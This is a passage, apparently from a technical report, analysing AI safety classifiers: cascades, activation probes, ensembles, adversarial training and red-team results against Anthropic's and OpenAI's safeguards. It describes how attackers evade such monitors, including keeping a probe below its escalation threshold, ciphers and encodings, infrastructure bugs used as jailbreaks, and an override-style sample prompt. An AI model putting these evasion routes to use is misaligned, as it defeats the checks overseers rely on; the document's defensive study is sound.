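If every classifier in an ensemble checks every message, the total computation is the sum of what each one uses. If they run in parallel, the delay is that of the slowest. The prices and speeds in BELLS-O can be used to estimate the cost and delay of combining three of its best systems on plainly worded requests.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
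|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $29 |
| All three, any flag | At least 94.9% | 1.7% to 2.0% | 0.72 | $222 |

Processing prompts in batches would cut Qwen3Guard's cost to about $4 per million prompts and the total to about $97. Without batching, checking the 375 million tweets from that day in 2022 would cost about $83,000, if each tweet cost as much to check as one of these prompts.

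When harmful prompts are rare, adding the other two models to Qwen3Guard would produce far more wrong flags than extra catches. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones, and Qwen3Guard alone misses 51 of them. The other two models can catch at most those 51, but would add about 17,000 wrong flags, nearly all from Ministral. Qwen3Guard's own false positive rate is uncertain because the test had only 300 harmless prompts. Even so, this ensemble would be hard to justify without raising Ministral's threshold or requiring a second classifier to agree with it.

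With five classifiers and five rewrites, the method must generate the rewrites and then run 30 classifications for each message. Chai and colleagues consider the running time practical, but generating text usually takes far longer than classifying it, and a person waiting for an assistant's reply would notice the delay.

The probe avoids most of this computation because it uses activations the assistant already produces. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Adding a probe to a text classifier therefore takes almost no extra computation, but doing the reverse means running the full classifier on every message it checks.

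## Screening cheaply before checking closely

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every message and passes only the suspicious ones to the full classifier, which uses more. The compute saved depends on how much the first stage uses and how many messages it passes on. The main risk is that the first stage misses a harmful message, because nothing checks that message again.

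### Cost and recall

Write c₁ and c₂ for the cost of running each stage on one item, and p for the share of items that the first stage passes on. The average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + p · c₂

The system flags a harmful item only if both stages flag it, so

recall = r₁ · r₂

where r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful items it receives. The false positive rate is the product f₁ · f₂ in the same way.

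Suppose the film forum receives a million messages, 100 of them spoilers. The first stage has a low threshold, so it catches 98% of the spoilers but also flags 10% of the harmless messages. The second stage checks only the flagged messages. It catches 90% of the spoilers among them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Spoilers | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the forum | 100 | 999,900 |
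| Go on to the second stage | 98 | 99,990 |
| Receive a final flag | 88 | 500 |

If the forum hid everything the first stage flagged, it would hide almost 100,000 harmless messages, and its precision would be 0.1%. In the cascade, those flags only lead to another check, and precision is 15%. The first stage can flag freely because its wrong flags use extra computation but almost never affect a member.

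The second stage never receives the two spoilers that the first stage misses, so improving the second stage can't raise recall above 98%. An operator should therefore set the first threshold for high recall and rely on the second stage to limit wrong flags.

This kind of cascade applies the "all" rule in sequence, so an evader has to fool only one of the classifiers, and the first is usually the weaker. But shared mistakes do less damage than in an ensemble that acts on any flag. If the second stage would have missed the same two spoilers as the first, the first stage's misses don't let any additional spoilers onto the forum.

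The prices and error rates that Waibl and colleagues measured show how much a platform might save. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and Ministral 3B screens every prompt at $29 per million, passing those it flags to Qwen3Guard, which costs $129 per million. Ministral would pass on about 1.8% of prompts, bringing the total to about $31 per million prompts screened. Recall would be between 87.8% and 92.9%, depending on how many harmful prompts both models miss, compared with 94.9% for Qwen3Guard alone. Lowering Ministral's threshold until it passed on 10% of prompts would raise the total to only $42 and should recover some of the lost recall.

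The total can never fall below c₁, however little the first stage passes on. The next table sets the second stage's cost at 1.

| First stage's cost | Share passed on | Total cost | Saving over running the second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.433 | 2.3 times |
| 1/3 | 1% | 0.343 | 2.9 times |
| Almost 0 | 10% | 0.100 | 10 times |
| Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 18 times |
| Almost 0 | 1% | 0.010 | 100 times |

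If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, sending a tenth as much traffic to the second stage saves only a little more compute. Reducing the first stage's compute to almost nothing saves far more.

### Anthropic's two-stage version

Anthropic first built its cascade from two text-based exchange classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used the extra-small classifier from their ensemble test as the first stage and the small one as the second. The extra-small classifier needed about a third as much compute. The first stage checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the second. If the small classifier's compute per exchange is 1, the cascade's average was therefore 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounted for 0.333, or 77% of the total.

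In line with the formulas, the team set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations on its own, and the first stage's so that it would flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming collections. Those collections contain past attacks, so they can't show how often the first stage would miss a new kind. The finished cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, almost the same as the single exchange classifier's 0.038%.

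It used 5.4 times less computation than that classifier, but only part of the reduction came from the cascade. The team had also moved to newer models and made the software that runs them more efficient. The team reports that the new second-stage classifier alone cut computation threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, although the formula gives 2.3.

The team's other figures suggest a more even split. If Anthropic's older separate classifiers used 100 units of compute, the exchange classifier used 150 and the two-stage version 27.8. The second stage accounted for 23% of those 27.8 units, or 6.4, while checking about a tenth of traffic, so using it to check everything would take about 64. On these numbers, newer models and engineering cut compute from 150 units to 64, and the cascade cut it from 64 to 27.8, a factor of 2.3 each time. All the inputs are rounded, so the cascade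 alone probably cut compute by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

The savings did not noticeably weaken the defence in the bounty programme. Red-teamers found serious failures at nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and needed 33 hours on average to find each. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, so the bounty result doesn't show what a well-equipped attacker could do.

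### A linear probe as the first stage

A linear probe reuses the assistant's own activations, so with a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero.

At each token t, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long list, ψₜ, and apply the probe's weights W and constant b to it:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

The result is a logit, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98% and −4 means about 2%. Probes that read only some of the layers miss more attacks.

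A larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, labeled each training exchange as a whole with the probability that it was harmful. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges didn't improve the probe. Because activations differ between models, a new assistant needs a new probe.

**Smoothing.** A single word can briefly produce a high logit in a harmless reply. If the assistant tells a member that "the butler killed the lights before the second act", the word "killed" might do so. During training, the probe therefore averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens:

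z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 20 and the other fifteen have −4, the average is (20 − 60)/16 = −2.5, which gives a probability of about 8%. Without smoothing, that token alone would give a probability of almost 100%. Sixteen consecutive tokens at 4 average 4, so a sustained harmful passage keeps its high score.

The team compared several window lengths and found the best results at around 16 tokens. A much longer window dilutes short harmful passages, and a much shorter one lets single tokens dominate. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which in its usual form is

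z̄ₜ = βz̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)zₜ

with β between 0 and 1. This needs only one stored number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits. The team didn't train with the moving average, so the probe operates under slightly different conditions from those it learned in.

The weighted loss is needed because the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete, but the training label describes the complete exchange. Suppose two replies share the same opening about the film's costumes, and then one names the murderer while the other continues about hats. Ordinary training would label every token of the shared opening harmful in the first example and harmless in the second. The probe could then do no better than predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, even though the opening is harmless.

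Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is more suspicious:

loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The sum in the second formula runs over all positions s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest logits, and the team set it to 1.

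If a harmful reply has 100 opening positions scored −4 and 20 revealing positions scored 4, each revealing position has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of an opening position. The opening carries 0.17% of the total weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. The total loss is 0.02. Equal weights would give a loss of 3.35 and train the probe to flag harmless-looking openings.

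In a harmless reply, the same rule heavily penalises false alarms. If 10 of 120 positions reach 4 and the rest stay at −4, those 10 receive 99.6% of the weight. The loss is 4.0, about eleven times what equal weights would give. This suits the probe because one high score anywhere in a reply can trigger a flag. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would fail here because it would also penalise the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

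Each change helped on its own, and combining them let the fewest attacks through. The combination also outperformed training the probe on the highest score reached so far. That method matches live use more directly, but the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring position in each example, which can make training difficult.

### The production system

The production system uses the probe to screen every exchange as the assistant writes. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

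z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, or 68%. If the classifier gives −5, the result is −0.6, or 35%. A strong enough classifier score can therefore outweigh the probe's. Because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, combining them can work better than using the classifier alone. On the team's collection of about 7,000 attacks, such a cascade let fewer through than running the classifier on everything, and it used about a hundredth of the computation.

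That hundredfold saving implies that only about 1% of exchanges went to the classifier, but the share was higher in real traffic. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system in shadow use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real exchanges without refusing any. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would therefore have led to 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the full system flagged.

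The total was 3.5 units, about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the two-stage version. Dividing 3.5 by 5.5% again gives about 64 units for running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything. The cascade with the probe therefore accounts for a factor of about 18 in the fortyfold reduction, and newer models and engineering account for the remaining factor of 2.3.

Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% added computation is for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for an assistant that takes less computation to run, because the second stage would still use roughly the same amount.

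Red-teamers found one serious failure in the production system, which took 30 hours of work. The table compares all four systems. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming that queries are independent.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
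| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Range | 10 to 32 | 1.1 to 32 | 2.9 to 21 | 0.1 to 28 |
| Production traffic refused or flagged | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Assistant protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the ranking by robustness is uncertain because the range for the production system's failure rate includes the observed rate of every other system. Before the last two tests, Anthropic also raised the bounty programme's top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, so the failure rates may understate how much the newer systems improved.

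Anthropic describes its production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system. Most of that drop came before the team added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe, since its own version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that version's, but higher than the rates of the two systems in between. The probe is a plausible cause of the increase because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but differences in traffic between assistants and periods may explain it instead.

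Anthropic also argues that the probe is harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate the assistant's output more easily than its internal activations. The red-teaming result is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect. An attacker can avoid the second classifier entirely by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold. Faults in the surrounding software can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and a cascade adds a handover between stages that can fail.

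### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cascade used both for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns either area, rather than looking for signs of an attack. If it does, a second model that reasons about OpenAI's policy decides which kind of threat, if any, the reply falls under and blocks high-risk replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two stages for a later, more capable model.

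On the film forum, a topic filter would send every message about the murder to the second stage, including "The murder scene was too long". A filter for suspicious messages would send only those that seem to give away the murderer. The topic filter therefore passes on more harmless text when the subject is popular, as code and biology are among users of AI assistants. But an evader has to hide the subject altogether, because an innocent-sounding purpose won't keep the message from the second stage. A topic filter also needs no retraining when the rules within a subject change. OpenAI says it can update the policy its reasoning model applies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

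Code words such as "teapot" could still hide the subject from a filter that reads only text. For GPT-6 Astra and the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI therefore runs topic classifiers on the assistant's activations as well as on the text. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to the second stage. The extra wrong flags from this "any" rule mostly add computation.

In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another activation classifier that looks for signs that a harmful reply is coming. When it finds them, the system pauses the reply while a separate check runs, then either blocks or resumes it. A false flag from the classifier causes a short wait for the user.

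For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the complete cascade on a deliberately difficult set of examples.

| Area | Prompt | Reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Assuming the overall figure counts a flag on either the prompt or the reply, recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity if the two checks' misses were independent. The actual figures are lower, so the two checks often miss the same conversations. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt adds less than one percentage point to the recall from checking the reply. The figures don't show which stage misses the harmful examples, but since the cascade's recall is the product of the stages' recalls, each stage must catch at least 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity examples it receives. The card doesn't give a matching false positive rate or the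 share of examples passed to the next stage, so the cascade's false alarms and computation can't be calculated.

OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The safeguards reduced the jailbroken model's score to 10.0%, and to 0% after OpenAI adjusted them. The final result shows that OpenAI fixed this weakness, but it is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new jailbreak.

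The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers could read the exact policy and the second stage's reasoning, and see its verdicts in real time. Real attackers lack this information, and Anthropic's bounty hunters presumably lacked it too, so the times the two groups took aren't comparable. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

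Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found new ones that it then had to address. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the assistant itself, so they don't measure the cascade alone.

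## Training classifiers on evasive examples

Running scores, ensembles and cascades all depend on their classifiers, and a classifier trained without disguised text will often misjudge it. Adversarial training means training a classifier on correctly labeled examples that were made to fool it. This can greatly raise recall on evasive text. But the classifier may learn to flag disguised text even when its content is harmless, and the gains usually shrink when a disguise differs from those in the training data.

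### The training loop

In adversarial training, developers search, by hand or with a program, for texts that the current classifier gets wrong. They label those texts correctly, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. Then they search again, because the new classifier makes different mistakes.

As a mathematical objective, the cycle is

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(y, f(x′; θ)) ]

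Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, and S(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x. A classifier with weights θ gives the altered text x′ the score f(x′; θ). The loss ℓ grows as that score moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is a search for the allowed alteration of each text with the highest loss. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training reduces the average of these worst-case losses.

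Madry and colleagues helped make this a standard defence in 2018 through their work on images. For an image, S(x) contains every picture whose pixel values differ from the original's by at most a tiny amount. The change is too small for people to see, so the original label stays correct.

Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no character lies a hundredth of the way from "b" to "d". Developers can make small numerical changes to a text's embedding, but the result usually doesn't match anything a person could type. Counting changed letters doesn't work either, as the film forum's classifier shows. The loss here is −ln(score), the cross-entropy for a text labelled as a spoiler.

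| Text | Still a spoiler? | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The butler did it | Yes | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| It was the butler | Yes | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| The buttler did it | Yes | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| The b*tler did it | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The butter did it | No | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The last text differs from the original by one letter but reveals no spoiler. If the search limited only the number of changed letters, it would pick this text for its high loss, label it a spoiler and train the classifier to flag remarks about butter. Restricting the search to texts with the same meaning would lead it to pick "The b*tler did it" instead. For text, S(x) therefore has to contain the edits that preserve meaning, however many characters they change.

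No program can test for meaning exactly, so developers use approximate rules. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a program that alters toxic messages until a classifier labels them harmless. It may change at most 10% of the words, each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original, and a separate language model must rate the two sentences as similar. Even with these rules, some of the altered messages were no longer toxic when ToxicTrap took replacement words from a language model's guesses.

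Trying every combination of edits would take too long, so ToxicTrap ranks the words by how much the toxicity score changes without each one. It then alters them in that order until the message passes. On tweets, this took an average of 48 calls to the classifier. At that rate, altering each of the 16,652 toxic tweets in the training data would take about 800,000 calls, and a full adversarial training loop would repeat them after every retraining.

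One-off augmentation takes fewer resources than the loop. Developers transform copies of the training texts by fixed rules, such as reversing them or swapping letters, and train once on the larger collection. The rules don't depend on which texts the classifier currently gets wrong, so much of the added data may be too easy to improve it. Unlike the loop, augmentation also doesn't include further searches for the weaknesses that remain after training.

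### Results from 2019 to 2023

People, rather than programs, can search for evasive examples. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked people to get offensive messages past a classifier, then retrained it on the messages that succeeded, collecting three rounds of data this way. The messages contained less profanity than those in existing collections and relied instead on figures of speech, negation and knowledge of the world, which a program that swaps letters would not produce. Training on them made the classifier more robust to further attempts. Including the preceding conversation also helped when the model's design let it distinguish that conversation from the message being classified.

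Dinan and colleagues published a training recipe that gives 60% of the weight to ordinary Wikipedia comments, 20% to messages written to fool the classifier and 20% to messages collected in the standard way. A mixture like this helps keep the classifier accurate on ordinary text.

Kurita and colleagues tested one-off augmentation alongside the restoration model described earlier. They disguised words from a list of toxic terms and added filler as before, first in the test data alone and then in the training data too. The table shows recall for a BERT-based classifier.

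| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| Altered text, before the added training | 60.4% | 34.2% |
| Altered text, after the added training | 76.5% | 44.6% |
| Share of the lost recall recovered | 52% | 27% |

Even in the better result, the classifier recovered only half of its lost performance, although the same program altered the training and test texts using the same word list. Real evaders would use other words and tricks. The result on tweets may be weaker because the training set was smaller, with 13,000 tweets compared with 159,000 comments.

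The added training also made the classifier slightly worse on ordinary comments. Recall fell by one percentage point, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.685 to 0.653. Precision therefore fell from about 55% to 51%. If 9.5% of the test comments were toxic, as in the whole collection, the false positive rate rose from about 8% to 9%. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the classifier had overfitted to the alterations, learning their particular details too closely.

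The ToxicTrap paper compares training a classifier on one attack with training it on several. The single-attack training used two versions of ToxicTrap, one that ranks words by deleting them and one that ranks them by replacing them with a placeholder. The mixed training set came from five other attack programs, so testing that classifier against ToxicTrap measured its robustness to an attack it had not trained on.

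| Training data | Success of the deletion version | Success of the placeholder version | Recall on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 71.5% | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| With examples from the same version | 22.0% | 11.2% | 71.9% and 72.3% |
| With examples from five other programs | 8.3% | 6.1% | 64.1% |

Training on the mixture protected the classifier better against an attack program it didn't include than training on that program did. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. That is likely, since most of these programs replace words or alter characters. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier would detect text disguised in an entirely different way.

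The mixture's advantage is also smaller than it looks. The success rates count only tweets that the classifier flagged before they were altered, and the classifier trained on the mixture flagged fewer toxic tweets. Multiplying recall by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough estimate of how many toxic tweets would still be caught. For the placeholder version, the estimate is 64% after training on the same attack and 60% after training on the mixture. For the deletion version, it is 56% and 59%. Because recall is averaged over three labels, one of them harmless, these estimates suggest only that the two kinds of training were about equally good.

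Attacks that still succeeded had to alter more of the tweet. With the placeholder version, the average share of changed words rose from 19% to 33% after training on either the same attack or the mixture. Both averages exceed the program's stated limit of 10%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The increase still matters, because a tweet with a third of its words altered is harder to read and easier to notice.

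### Training data from written rules

Collecting attacks one at a time suits a policy that already has many examples. For a new or narrow policy, developers can have a language model write the examples. Anthropic did this for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screened requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers on evasive examples. The company first writes a constitution, a list of rules that defines which content the classifiers should allow or block. Claude then writes many requests and replies of each kind. The company varies the form of these texts, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. It also adds a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor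 to reduce wrong refusals.

A film forum could use the same method. Its constitution might allow discussion of costumes and forbid naming the murderer. A language model would write hundreds of messages for each rule, and the developers would reverse the text of some, misspell others and translate the rest. Labeling takes little extra work because the rule used to generate each message determines its label. When the forum changes its rules, it can generate new data without waiting for members to break them.

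This is closer to broad augmentation than to the full loop because the variations don't depend on the classifier's current mistakes. Developers can turn it into a loop by adding to the constitution or the variations whenever red-teamers succeed.

Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers cut the prompts' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

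The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. It amounted to 0.38% of 5,000 conversations, or 19, which is too few to distinguish reliably from chance. The jailbreak result is more precise, but it comes from a fixed set of machine-written attacks, and the classifiers had also trained on machine-written text in jailbreak styles. The success rate also depends on how replies are graded. The grading instructions in the full *Constitutional Classifiers* paper require a reply to cover a minimum number of topics from a reference list, so a different minimum would change the rate.

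Results were less favourable when testers could adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration with eight forbidden questions to the public. It counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and they held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a strategy that Anthropic considered borderline. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical.

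Ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier were among the most successful methods. Training on varied forms evidently had not prepared it for every form people could think of. Attacking the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

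### Harmless twins

If the film forum adds 100 reversed spoilers to its training data and no other reversed text, a classifier can get all 100 right by flagging all reversed text, without learning to read it. Yang and colleagues' decoding system may have learned this shortcut.

A harmless twin removes the shortcut. For each evasive example, the developers add a harmless text in the same form.

| | Spoiler | Harmless twin |
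|---|---|---|
| Plain | The butler did it | The butler is great |
| Reversed | ti did reltub ehT | taerg si reltub ehT |

If half the reversed texts are spoilers, flagging every reversed text is right only half the time. A classifier that detects only the reversal does best by scoring each text 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training can reduce the loss further only if the classifier finds some difference in content. The spoiler's non-spoiler twin also mentions the butler because, if it were about popcorn, the classifier could tell the two apart by looking for "reltub" ("butler" reversed).

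*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, applies this idea on a large scale. It describes guard models that monitor AI agents for threats such as instructions to override an agent's rules, theft of private data and dangerous use of tools. The team defined 185 types of threat and gave each definition to 74 open language models, which each wrote pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless. For example, one risky text orders the assistant to replace its instructions and answer everything without review. The harmless version begins with the same words but continues "please answer my questions more concisely".

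The pairs then pass through several checks:

- Another model labels each text without following any instructions inside it, and the team discards the text if this label disagrees with the intended one.
- Software removes near-duplicates among the risky texts and among the harmless ones, but never compares the two groups, because that would delete the twins.
- A translation model extends the collection to 133 languages, and the team discards translations whose label has changed.
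- A larger model labels everything again, and the team keeps only the texts on which it agrees.

This left 935,405 requests, 54% of them harmless, and 274,034 replies.

The faster version of the guard uses a separate small classifier, called a head, for each area of risk. Each head takes the activations of the same language model as input, and that model's weights stay fixed during training. Besides twins, each head trains on examples of other risks and on ordinary harmless text, so that it doesn't classify every threat as the risk it covers. There are at most three such negative examples for each positive one. Many positive examples have no twin. The head for attempts to override instructions trained on 106,265 positive examples and 88,400 twins, and the head for malicious code trained on 147,935 positive examples and 46,562 twins.

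The team did not train a version without twins, so the twins' separate effect is unknown. In another experiment, the team trained new heads on Llama Guard 3 with the same data but left the model itself unchanged. The results show that twins alone don't prevent wrong flags. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and sample counts. The first pair of columns covers the team's own test requests, and the second covers requests adapted from five public collections.

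| Guard | Recall, own test | False positive rate, own test | Recall, public collections | False positive rate, public collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, written reasoning | 98.6% | 4.2% | 97.6% | 33% |
| SingGuard-NSFA, fast heads | 98.7% | 5.4% | 98.9% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 2.3% | 87.0% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 with new heads | 94.1% | 23% | 97.3% | 64% |

On the team's own test, the new heads raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 52.5% to 94.1%, but they also increased its false positive rate tenfold. The team describes this as rebalancing precision and recall, though an operator would mainly notice that the classifier now flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless test requests.

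SingGuard's own fast heads, trained on the same twins, had a false positive rate of 5.4%. This is probably because the team had already trained the underlying model to analyse these threats, so the activations that the heads use as input separated the twins better. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it agrees with Kurita and colleagues' finding that classifiers more easily fooled before adversarial training also tended to do worse after it.

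On the public collections, every version wrongly flagged at least a third of the harmless requests. Those requests must be unusually difficult, since the unmodified Llama Guard 3 flagged half of them, and real traffic would be easier. But the best version's rate still rose from 4% on the team's own test to 33% on the public collections, which suggests that the team's test overstates performance, since it was built by much the same process as the training data. The team acknowledges that its self-made benchmarks may inflate the results.

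### Training on conversations

A classifier for conversational evasion needs whole conversations to train on, but few real ones are available, so researchers generate them by having language models attack an assistant. The largest such collection in this field is XGuard-Train, which *X-Teaming* (2025) introduced alongside the X-Teaming attack program. It is based on 10,000 harmful aims, each with two to five attack plans that use different personas and approaches. One language model carried out the plans against three assistants, producing 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 exchanges.

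The collection was meant for training assistants, so its makers replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with helpful refusals. This makes the collection safer to publish but less useful for training an exchange classifier, which needs examples of harmful replies to learn what to block.

| Training set | Attacks | Other material | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 20,000 conversations from XGuard-Train | 10,000 ordinary conversations | An assistant to refuse |
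| Red-Queen-Guard | 11,200 pairs of replies to multi-turn attacks | None listed | An assistant to prefer the safe reply |
| Defensive M2S | 385 conversations | 394 harmless conversations | A guard model |
| TRACE | 4,000 conversations | 3,000 harmless conversations, 600 of them on sensitive subjects | An assistant to assess the conversation first |

Miah and colleagues rebuilt the first two to compare them with TRACE. X-Guard includes one ordinary conversation for every two attacks, for much the same reason that Dinan and colleagues gave most of the weight to ordinary comments. But ordinary conversations can't serve as matched counterparts to the attacks, because they differ in subject and structure as well as purpose.

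The training data also lacks very long conversations. Kim kept only conversations with at least eight user messages, so that the guard would learn from long ones. This left 779 conversations, averaging 10.6 user messages, which is still short compared with conversations where a purpose emerges over thirty messages or several weeks.

*SafeDream* comes closest to providing harmless counterparts to attack conversations, with matched pairs whose attacks come from XGuard-Train. Training on these pairs would prevent a classifier from using topic or length as a shortcut, but it could learn to recognise which model had written the text instead. A Qwen model wrote the attackers' messages in XGuard-Train, while GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations. SingGuard avoids this problem by having the same model write both halves of a pair, and developers of conversation datasets could do the same.

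### Disguises and patterns missing from the training data

A classifier that learns one encoding may not recognize another. If it was trained on text with every letter shifted by three places, it has no rule for a shift of seven unless it has learned letter shifts in general. Kurita and colleagues point out a similar problem with misspellings, where swapping two letters breaks different words into different fragments, so the classifier may find no consistent pattern to learn. They also cite a 2018 machine translation study by Belinkov and Bisk, in which training on artificial errors helped with similar errors but not with those that people naturally make.

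For a known encoding, a fixed decoder is a better defence than training. Training is more useful for disguises without a fixed code, such as misspellings, paraphrases and figures of speech, where many variants resemble each other.

Conversation patterns transfer unevenly too. TRACE's training cut the success of two unseen attack programs to nearly a third, but Mishra and colleagues' recurrent network scored worse than chance on some kinds of attack left out of its training. Attacks from different programs may all escalate gradually towards a forbidden request, while splitting a request into fragments and slowly collecting personal details have little in common. Adding more conversations of a familiar kind is unlikely to close the gap on unfamiliar ones.

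### The cost of correct labels

Adversarial training only works if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts. Kurita and colleagues used 800 human ratings to check 200 comments, which was enough to test a simple set of alterations but not to label a training set. At one minute per text, a person would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, to label SingGuard's 1.2 million requests and replies.

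Language models make the task affordable but add their own errors. SingGuard's labelling model and final checking model are both from the Qwen3.5 family, so they may make the same mistakes. The guard is also built on Qwen3.5, and three of the seven models that voted on the test labels are Qwen models. Any errors that all of them share would count as correct answers in the test.

Discarding every text on which the models disagree removes wrong labels, but it also removes texts that are hard to judge, which may be the ones a classifier could learn most from. To save human time, the models could label the clear cases and people could decide a sample of the disputed ones.

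### Updating after release

Training data can't cover disguises that nobody has thought of, so developers have to update classifiers after release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can learn from a few examples of a new attack.

One study used six strategies for getting past an assistant's safeguards, including encoded requests and gradual escalation. The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each strategy. The model summarised how the strategy worked and wrote 1,000 imitations of it with other harmful aims. The researchers then retrained Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and on harmless prompts from WildChat, and measured the results on three assistants.

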